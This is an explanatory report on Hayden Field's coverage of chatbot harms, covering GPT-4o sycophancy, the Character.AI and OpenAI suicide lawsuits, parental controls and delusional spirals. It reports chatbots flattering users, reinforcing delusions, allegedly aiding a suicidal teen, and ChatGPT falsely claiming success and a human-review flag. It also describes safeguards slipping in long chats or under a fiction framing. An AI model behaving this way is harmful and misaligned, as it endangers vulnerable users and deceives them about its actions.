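# Hayden Field's reporting on chatbot harms, teen safety and the lawsuits against AI companies

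## Before August 2025: Field's beat, the first Character.AI lawsuit and the problem of flattering chatbots

Hayden Field is a New York-based journalist who has covered artificial intelligence for The Verge, a technology news site, since 2 June 2025. She previously covered it as a senior reporter at the newsletter Tech Brew (HR Brew, *Hayden Field*) and then at CNBC. In announcing her arrival, The Verge (2025) highlighted her CNBC stories on fundraising at Elon Musk's company xAI, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into large AI firms and OpenAI employees' worries about donating their equity. In her new, wider role, she would lead coverage of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and also report on how people use their products, how those products change society and how regulators respond (Roush, 2025, *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter*).

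This report covers only her reporting on chatbot harm, which belongs to both halves of that job. It concerns people who came to harm after long conversations with chatbots (programs that converse in ordinary language), the lawsuits their families brought, and the parental controls and age checks that companies then introduced. Before she joined The Verge, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered people too much.

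### How a chatbot comes to flatter its user

The chatbots in these cases all run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. The model writes a reply one small piece at a time, using everything in the conversation so far: the company's instructions, the description of any character the chatbot is playing, the user's messages and the chatbot's own earlier replies. It calculates which words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. As a result, a user's own wording heavily shapes the answer, as Barron (2025) points out in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, a long New York Times Magazine account of the Florida case. If the user and the chatbot have been writing a love story for weeks, the most likely next reply continues it.

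Whether a chatbot flatters its users depends largely on a stage of training that comes after it learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage step by step. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers. It then gives the model prompts, scores the responses on several "reward signals" (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

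Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when the user is wrong or in danger. Training can produce it even if nobody at the company wants it. For example, if people click "thumbs up" more often when the model admires a weak business plan than when it answers candidly, and those clicks count towards the score used in training, the model becomes more likely to respond with admiration in other conversations too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites evidence for this mechanism from a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, which used 266 common misconceptions and found that models trained to imitate human preferences often favoured a persuasive answer endorsing the mistake over an accurate one correcting it.

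On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, by the company's count, and people soon posted examples. In one, collected by Georgetown Law, the chatbot praised a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. In another, a user reported that the chatbot had insisted he or she was a messenger from God. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a post that Fortune quoted. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

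*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI published a more specific explanation on 2 May. The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

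That account is unusually frank, but it is the company's own, and OpenAI presented its diagnosis of the cause as an early assessment. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no independent check of them. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* includes a comment from Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. The problem continued after the rollback and was not limited to OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. According to figures quoted by Willison, it found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

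The April episode is a documented case, from inside a leading company, of a model becoming more agreeable because of how people rated it, and of tests that missed the change. It cannot explain the death in Florida. The boy had been using another company's product, and he died three months before GPT-4o reached ChatGPT in May 2024. The faulty update was also live for only a few days, too short to account for exchanges that went on for months.

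### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI offers AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, a partner, a therapist or a fictional character. Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and its app-store rating was for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, and many of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises what his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges happened next. Within a couple of months he had become addicted. He withdrew to his room, left the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and attributed his troubles to social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it,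 exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys character and died by suicide.

In the chat logs, Barron reports, the Daenerys character objected when Sewell wrote openly about suicide, and a "therapist" character told him to talk to his family or call a hotline. But when he wrote of "coming home" to Daenerys, the replies were warm and impatient. In his last exchange he asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the character asked him to do so. One would expect this from a program that predicts the next word, because text that follows a mention of suicide tends to express concern, and a lover in a romance who talks of coming home is usually welcomed.

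Engineers had met this difficulty before at Google, where Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot that the company declined to release. Former members of that team told Barron anonymously that they could get the model to respond properly to explicit talk of suicide, but that people in despair often speak indirectly, which was much harder to handle. The team's head of safety wrote a memo on such situations and later followed the founders to Character.AI. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's model and rehired both founders.

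Garcia, a lawyer, sued the company (formally Character Technologies), Shazeer, De Freitas and Google in October 2024. The Verge (2024) reported her central claim that the app was "unreasonably dangerous" and lacked safeguards although the company marketed it to children. Barron calls the suit the first in a US federal court to accuse an AI firm of causing a user's death. Tech Policy Press lists legal grounds including strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

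Character Technologies replied that a chatbot's output is speech, that users have a First Amendment right to receive it, and that the whole suit must therefore fail. Earlier cases favored the company. Parents had sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and the makers of Dungeons & Dragons and Mortal Kombat over deaths, and Barron notes that they lost each time. Garcia's lawyers answered that, unlike those songs and games, text a model generates from probabilities does not express anyone's ideas.

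Judge Anne Conway heard the arguments on 28 April 2025, the same day OpenAI was rolling back its update, and ruled in May. She let the company invoke its users' rights, as earlier courts had let a beer vendor argue for its customers. But the company had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were similar. She wrote that it had failed to say why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they were "at this stage".

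With those last three words, Conway left open whether the output is protected speech, which both camps have tended to overlook. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, took the decision to mean that it is not. FIRE, a free-speech group that backed the company's request for an immediate appeal, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the defence would take the decision as an invitation to try again later in the case. The critics' worry is serious. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh told Barron that if AI output had no protection, Congress might forbid chatbots to criticise the government. In July 2025 Conway refused the immediate appeal because the case would go forward even if the companies won it, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate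 appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

### What the family has to prove

At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The ruling therefore did not establish why Sewell died, but it set out what Garcia would have to show at trial. The later suits against chatbot companies depend on much the same questions.

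One route is strict product liability, which requires the plaintiff to prove that the company sold a defective product and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The obstacle is that American courts generally do not count ideas, words or images as products. Conway ruled that the app's design choices could support such a claim, but what its characters said could not. Garcia had complained of several design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and pausing to "type". The ruling gives later plaintiffs a reason to focus their complaints on an app's features and say as little as possible about what its chatbots say.

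Negligence is the other main route. The plaintiff must show that the company owed the user a duty of care and breached it, and that harm resulted. Florida law normally requires people to prevent another person's suicide only if they have taken that person into custody, as a hospital does. Conway found no authority for extending that exception to an app. She relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. The old warnings inside Google mattered here because Garcia used them to argue that the defendants knew of the danger. The warnings also helped keep Google in the case, on the theories that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly assisted Character Technologies. In the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, a Google spokesman denies that the company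 had any role in designing or managing Character.AI's models.

Either way, the plaintiff must prove causation, which is probably the hardest part. A defence lawyer could have pointed to Sewell's diagnosed conditions and the chatbot's replies discouraging suicide. Garcia would have answered that his decline began after he downloaded the app and that its design kept him using it. For her claim that the company failed to warn families, she also had to show that a warning would have changed what happened; she said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the risks. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the case to proceed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell and Garcia had not been present to witness it.

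No jury will weigh that evidence if the parties complete their settlement. The judge had set the trial for November 2026, but on 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims", Field's colleague Feiner reported in *Character.AI and Google settle teen suicide and self-harm suits*. The agreement covers Character.AI, both its founders and Google, and the parties did not announce its terms. Duffy counts four more settled cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. By the time of the settlement, Character.AI had added parental controls and barred minors from open-ended chats.

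The settlement came before any appeals court had ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. Families who sue other companies can cite Conway's reasoning, but other courts don't have to follow it. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents became the first of these families to sue OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

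## August and September 2025: the Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's promises on teen safety

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his phone for signs of bullying or an online dare gone wrong, and instead found months of conversations with the chatbot about suicide. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco.

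Kashmir Hill of The New York Times broke the story, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. Hendrix, in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2025), also credits NBC News. In its first comment, a statement to reporters carried by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it was "deeply saddened by Mr. Raine's passing" and that its thoughts were with his family.

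After the Times article and the backlash that followed, OpenAI published a much longer blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, according to The Verge's 27 August story *OpenAI will add parental controls for ChatGPT following teen's death*, which Field may not have written. The timing suggests that criticism pushed the company to say more, but the family also filed its suit that day, which gave OpenAI another reason to respond.

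In its blog post, OpenAI said that parental controls would come "soon" and that it was working on an update to GPT-5, its newest model, to help calm people in distress. It was only "exploring" an emergency contact whom users could reach with one click, and an option for ChatGPT to alert that person itself in severe cases. It also admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The Verge relied on the complaint for Adam's side and on the blog post for OpenAI's. It added an account of how quickly the company had moved from offering condolences to promising new features.

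### What the Raines allege

The *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025 gives the fullest version of the family's case. According to the complaint, Adam's conversations with ChatGPT moved from schoolwork to loneliness and anxiety in late 2024, and then to suicide. ChatGPT responded with sympathy and kept the conversation going. When Adam wrote that he was close only to the chatbot and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The Raines allege that it also gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans and offered to draft a note. In *Questions for the Record*, his answers to senators, Raine wrote that when ChatGPT did hold back, it asked whether Adam wanted the information for a piece of writing, and continued once he said he was building a character.

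The family blames all this on the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They point to its human-like warmth, its sycophancy and its memory of personal details, which OpenAI turned on by default. Judge Conway's distinction in the Garcia case between an app's features and its characters' words is harder to apply here, because much of the Raines' evidence is what ChatGPT wrote. The family also sues under California's Unfair Competition Law and brings a "survival action", which lets Adam's heirs pursue claims he could have brought himself.

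The October version also made the accusation more serious. In August the family had alleged that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate testing to get ahead of Google. Now they alleged that it had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide. The family's lawyers, in *News Alert* (2025), call this change in the accusation a shift "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". According to the complaint, ChatGPT originally had to refuse requests about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI instructed the model to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to change the subject or leave the conversation. On 12 February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

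Those instructions do not by themselves prove a bad motive. The family accepts that the model still had to avoid encouraging self-harm, and its complaint describes other rules that required the model to refuse such requests and offer crisis resources. A company could have a decent reason for wanting a chatbot to keep talking when someone confides in it. The Raines would have to prove that OpenAI changed the rules to keep people talking, and that the change affected what happened to Adam. They note that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. But by their own count, OpenAI's software was already flagging two or three messages a week in December, so his crisis had begun before the second change.

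The more damaging allegation for a jury may be that OpenAI had the warning signs in its own records. The company's moderation software scores messages for signs of self-harm. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age as 16. Nobody contacted his family, and the software never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. The Raines also say the software missed the most urgent warning, giving the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of zero.

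A figure from the complaint became prominent in September, when Matthew Raine testified to the Senate that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Field reported that number but left out his comparison, "six times more often than Adam did himself". The complaint lists 213 mentions by Adam, a ratio of almost exactly six to one, and Fortune gave both numbers. It is unclear who did the counting, because the complaint presents the totals as something OpenAI's systems tracked, while Raine's written answers attribute them to "our analysis of the chats". The ratio is a poor measure of how much ChatGPT encouraged suicide, since chatbots tend to write at greater length than their users and a reply urging Adam to call a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention.

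### Altman's plan and the Senate hearing

On 16 September, hours before the hearing at which Raine testified, Altman published a plan to treat teenagers differently from adults. Field covered both events in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will stop talking about suicide with teens*. Altman wrote in his post that OpenAI was trying to balance privacy, freedom and teen safety, and admitted that these principles conflict.

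To identify teenagers, OpenAI would build software that estimates a user's age from how that person uses ChatGPT, which means analysing adults' behaviour too. When in doubt, it would apply the under-18 rules, so some adults would face restrictions meant for children. In some cases or countries it might ask for ID. Teenagers would lose some freedom and privacy as well. ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide or self-harm, "even in a creative writing setting". If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm seemed imminent.

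The rule on creative writing would close the gap that Raine described in his written answers. Age prediction might have made less difference to Adam, because his family says ChatGPT had already stored his age. If so, OpenAI needed rules that applied to a 16-year-old rather than a way to predict his age.

The hearing took place before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025), its chairman, Josh Hawley, had asked executives from Meta and other companies to appear, but they declined. Megan Garcia testified about her son Sewell. A Texas mother using the name Jane Doe testified that her son had harmed himself after using Character.AI, even though the family had set screen-time limits and parental controls. Raine asked Altman to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. Senator Dick Durbin promoted the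 AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue AI companies under federal law for harm their systems cause.

Field's article is valuable mainly because it presented Altman's proposal of new rules for some users alongside Raine's demand that the company keep the model off the market until it could vouch for its safety.

In the article, Field quoted Raine's version of a remark Altman made on the day Adam died, about releasing AI systems and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine condensed the wording but kept the gist. The complaint has a longer passage from a TED conference, where Altman was answering a question about the departure of safety staff and also said that the stakes would increase.

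The other detail is the statement that three in four teenagers are "currently" using AI companions, which Field attributed to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Torney said in his opening remarks that they were "already using" them, but when Durbin asked him to repeat the figure, he said that three in four "have used" them. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) gives the poll result as 72% who "have used AI companions", with over half using them regularly. The figure therefore includes teenagers who had tried one and stopped, so it overstates how many use them now.

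### From the promises to the parental controls

OpenAI had already announced its parental controls on 2 September, a week after the lawsuit. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *ChatGPT to get parental controls after teen's death*, OpenAI said that within a month parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, set rules for how ChatGPT responded and receive an alert if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. MediaPost's *OpenAI Says It Will Roll Out Parental Controls For ChatGPT* reported that they would also be able to turn off memory and chat history.

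The company added that it would share its progress over the next 120 days, and did not mention the Raine case, as Al Jazeera noted in *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen's suicide*. Raine told the senators that OpenAI had asked for 120 days "to think about it". That was unfair with regard to the main controls, which the company had promised within a month and launched on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes them.

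| Measure | What OpenAI had said | Position on 29 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts | Promised on 2 September | Launched |
| Memory and chat history | Parents could turn off both | A switch for memory; none listed for chat history |
| Distress alerts | Promised on 2 September | Launched, with human review |
| Emergency contact | Under consideration on 26 August | Not among the new features |
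| Contacting the authorities | Planned on 16 September | OpenAI still working out the process |
| Age prediction | Under development on 16 September | Still under development |

To link accounts, a parent sends an invitation that the teenager has to accept, or the teenager invites the parent. Linking automatically reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Only parents can switch this filter off. The arrangement depends on the teenager's cooperation, since the teenager can later unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT notifies the parent if that happens.

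Parents can then set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT will not work, disable voice conversations and image generation, and keep the teenager's chats from being used to train future models. They can also turn off memory, so that ChatGPT stops saving details about the teenager and using them in later replies. This setting is directly relevant to the Raines' complaint about GPT-4o, but memory stays on unless a parent turns it off.

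Distress alerts start with software that looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. A small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI warned that it would sometimes raise a false alarm but argued that this was better than staying silent. Missed cases are the more serious worry, because the reviewers see only the conversations the software flags.

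OpenAI said that, until age prediction was ready, parental controls would be the most effective way to get teenagers onto the stricter settings. A teenager whose parents had not linked an account could therefore miss out on those settings. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a separate teen version, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

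Child-safety advocates objected less to the controls than to the idea that they would be enough. Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the design, and the launch post quotes Torney calling them "a good starting point" but "just one piece of the puzzle". Two weeks earlier he had told the Senate that "voluntary industry commitments" could not solve the problem. His organisation wanted Congress to require reliable age checks and safety testing, limit under-18s' access to AI companions and make companies liable for harm.

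Raine objected to making parents responsible at all. He wrote that OpenAI should make the product safe in the first place, and that ChatGPT should never discuss self-harm with a minor. His own experience supports the first point. He and his wife had thought of ChatGPT as a homework helper, and parents who see no danger have little reason to link accounts or look for a memory setting. OpenAI's later report on the controls doesn't show how many families they reach. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no numbers.

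The launch also met only part of what the Raines had asked the court to order. ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* lists their requests as parental controls, age verification for every user, an automatic end to conversations about suicide or self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI had introduced parental controls and was working on estimating users' ages instead of verifying them. Its launch post offered no outside audits, so the public still had to rely on the company's own account of how well the new system worked.

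### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025, arguing mainly that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company also said Adam had described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted in his last weeks.

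These claims do not necessarily contradict the family's. Over thousands of exchanges, ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous answers at other times. Adam could also have been at risk before he started using ChatGPT and at greater risk afterwards. The dispute is partly about which passages matter, and outsiders cannot judge that from the extracts each side has chosen. OpenAI said the complaint had quoted selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the family wanted to keep only some of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

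OpenAI's other arguments would limit its liability regardless of what the transcripts contain. Field's colleague Richard Lawler reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (2025) that the company blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. OpenAI's terms bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The company also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for material other people supply. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

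"Unforeseeable" looks like the weakest part of this defence. OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide before Adam used ChatGPT, so it plainly expected some users to have them. The company could still argue that it did not foresee a user getting around its safeguards the way Adam did, though the Raines say ChatGPT itself suggested how to do it.

A jury is unlikely to decide these questions soon. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI for coordinated handling and paused them all until a judge was assigned to oversee them. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the Raine suit, was among the groups that had asked for coordination to avoid duplicated work and inconsistent rulings. The pause delayed the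 Raines' case, which they had filed months before the others.

The group of cases had grown to about two dozen by July 2026, and lawyers told the court that the total could soon reach 50 or more, in litigation that might last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 4 August, about a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

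## September 2025: Field's interview with Kashmir Hill on delusions and failing safeguards

On 18 September 2025, two days after the Senate hearing, The Verge's podcast Decoder released an interview with Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who broke the Raine story. Field, standing in for the usual host, Nilay Patel, had recorded it a few days before Altman announced his plan for teenagers. Most of the reporting discussed in The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025) is Hill's, but Field also gave her own opinions, more freely than in her news stories.

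Field and Hill talked mainly about delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a chatbot reinforces a user's false belief. The press also calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Many of the people affected are adults, so parental controls and teen accounts don't protect them.

### Field's own views

Field felt there were almost "no meaningful, real safeguards right now" against these spirals, because the spirals vary so much. Software can look for talk of suicide, but it is harder to write a rule that catches both a user who thinks the world is a simulation and one who thinks he has reinvented mathematics. OpenAI had more or less conceded the point three weeks earlier in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), where it wrote that its first protections had concentrated on acute self-harm. If someone who had not slept for two nights announced that they were invincible and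 could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might take this for play and encourage it.

OpenAI's later figures also support her. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The August version of GPT-5, which people were using when Field spoke, behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and its replacement did so in 92%. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so the August version would have done better in ordinary use.

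Field also asked whether OpenAI had "oversold" its parental controls, which she thought teenagers could easily get around. Hill said it was too early to tell. Character.AI's version required the teenager to send the parent an invitation, and the company had admitted to Hill that not many families were using it. Field pointed out that OpenAI's controls also needed an invitation, although parents can send it themselves.

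In her broadest criticism, she said many people accuse AI companies of focusing on an undefined future catastrophe, partly to raise their valuations and partly to avoid dealing with the harm their models already do to vulnerable groups, including people struggling with their mental health. OpenAI's testing supports the charge of neglect, since the company didn't add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025. The motive is harder to show. The two concerns also compete less than the criticism implies. The people who pressed the companies about delusions included Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI warning that the labs were moving too fast.

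Field had evidence of the problem in her own inbox. For months, people had been writing to her about discoveries they had made with a chatbot, with a fervour she had not seen in earlier messages. At first, many wrote about distrust of the government and about people chasing them for vital information. Later, they wrote about sentient beings trapped inside chatbots. Field warned that she was not using this "anecdotal evidence" to draw wider conclusions. A journalist who covers AI will also hear from such people more than most.

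The same themes appeared in other users' chats. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm. AI sentience and pseudoscientific theories were each a theme in nine of the 19 logs. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages. Because these users had come forward, many through a support group, the study describes what spirals look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

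### How a spiral builds

Hill described a feedback loop between a chatbot's reliance on the conversation so far and its tendency to agree. If a user offers a vague idea about numbers, for example, and the chatbot calls it insightful, that praise and the user's more confident response both become part of the text that shapes the next reply. After a hundred such rounds, the chatbot is most likely to announce another breakthrough, because advice to get some sleep wouldn't fit the story so far.

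A chatbot's memory feature carries the loop from one chat into the next. Hill had met people who took this as proof that they were talking to a living being, because "it's still there" when they opened a new chat. Field said she keeps memory off or does not sign in, which makes it easier to treat the chatbot as a stranger.

The safeguards can also fail in long conversations. OpenAI admitted in its August post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then break its own rules many messages later. Hill therefore disliked the industry's term "jailbreaking" for getting around safeguards, because it suggests technical skill. One woman she interviewed had got past ChatGPT's ban on erotic role-play just by talking to it for long enough.

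Hill kept returning to the case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto. She and her colleague Dylan Freedman had obtained the full transcript of his ChatGPT conversation for a Times story, which DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints. In May 2025 Brooks watched a video about pi with his son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation drifted into physics, and ChatGPT called one of his remarks "incredibly insightful". At midnight, eight hours after the first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He had not finished high school, so it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

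Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times in 21 days, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. It was basing its answers on a long conversation already full of statements that he was right, and each reassurance added another. When he wanted proof that his mathematics could break encryption, ChatGPT wrote some real programs, made little progress and then pretended to have succeeded. He wrote to security agencies and experts, and almost nobody replied. ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious.

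Brooks broke free of the delusion by describing the whole affair to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Hill and Freedman then gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the middle of his ChatGPT conversation and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. This is the story's best evidence for the feedback loop, because Gemini had rejected the theory when it was given the theory without the conversation history.

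Adler later read the full transcript as well. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports his finding that once Brooks had seen through the delusion, ChatGPT repeatedly told him it had flagged the conversation for human review. ChatGPT could not do this, but it was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, contacted the company to make sure. He also concluded that OpenAI already had software that could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but had not connected it to anything that would intervene. This slightly qualifies Field's remark about missing safeguards, since some of the tools existed but the company was not using them.

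### What might have stopped it

Field acknowledged that if there were one simple solution, "we would have heard it". OpenAI mainly proposed sending sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The company said that GPT-5-thinking applied its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But the software first has to detect that something is wrong. Brooks mostly sounded excited, and ChatGPT detected his distress only after the delusion had collapsed and he told it how bad he felt.

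Hill preferred to look at behaviour. A company could check on anyone who uses a chatbot for six or eight hours a day for weeks, or who keeps asking whether they are crazy. Brooks, whose 300 hours averaged 14 a day, would have met both tests. Hill quoted Yudkowsky's remark that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like another daily user". OpenAI's safety research lead, Andrea Vallone, told the Times that the company wants people to return regularly but not to stay for hours. If so, usage checks would do little harm to its business, but they would mean closer monitoring of everyone, including people who use ChatGPT all day for work.

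Experts had also told Hill that chatbots should stop pretending to have tastes and should often remind users that they are talking to a machine. In August, OpenAI had introduced reminders to take breaks. Reminders alone seem a weak remedy, since every one of Brooks's conversations carried a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the chatbot still insisted that all of it was true. Adler's suggestion of nudging people to start a new chat looks more promising, because it removes some of the history that feeds the loop, unless the chatbot's memory brings it back.

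For suicidal users, the experts wanted a "warm handoff", in which the system does everything it can to get the person talking to a trained human. Hill noticed that ChatGPT had given Adam Raine a crisis number but never asked whether he had called it.

None of this was compulsory. Field said in her introduction that regulation of any kind seemed "pretty much off the table", although the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had announced an inquiry on the day of the recording. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to describe how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release (FTC, 2025). The commissioners voted 3–0 for the inquiry, which was a research study with no specific law-enforcement purpose. It concentrated on children and teenagers, so it would not have covered someone like Brooks.

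### Later tests of the models

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) provided the most direct check on the interview's claims. The study used 14 opening messages drawn from an earlier benchmark, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, signs of mania and pseudoscience. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusion. Each opening message was tested on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which software developers use. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each, or 1,120 replies.

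Two research assistants graded every reply for eight behaviours, rating each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are averages per reply and can exceed 3 because a reply may contain several instances.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, website | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the story or emotion | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
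| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

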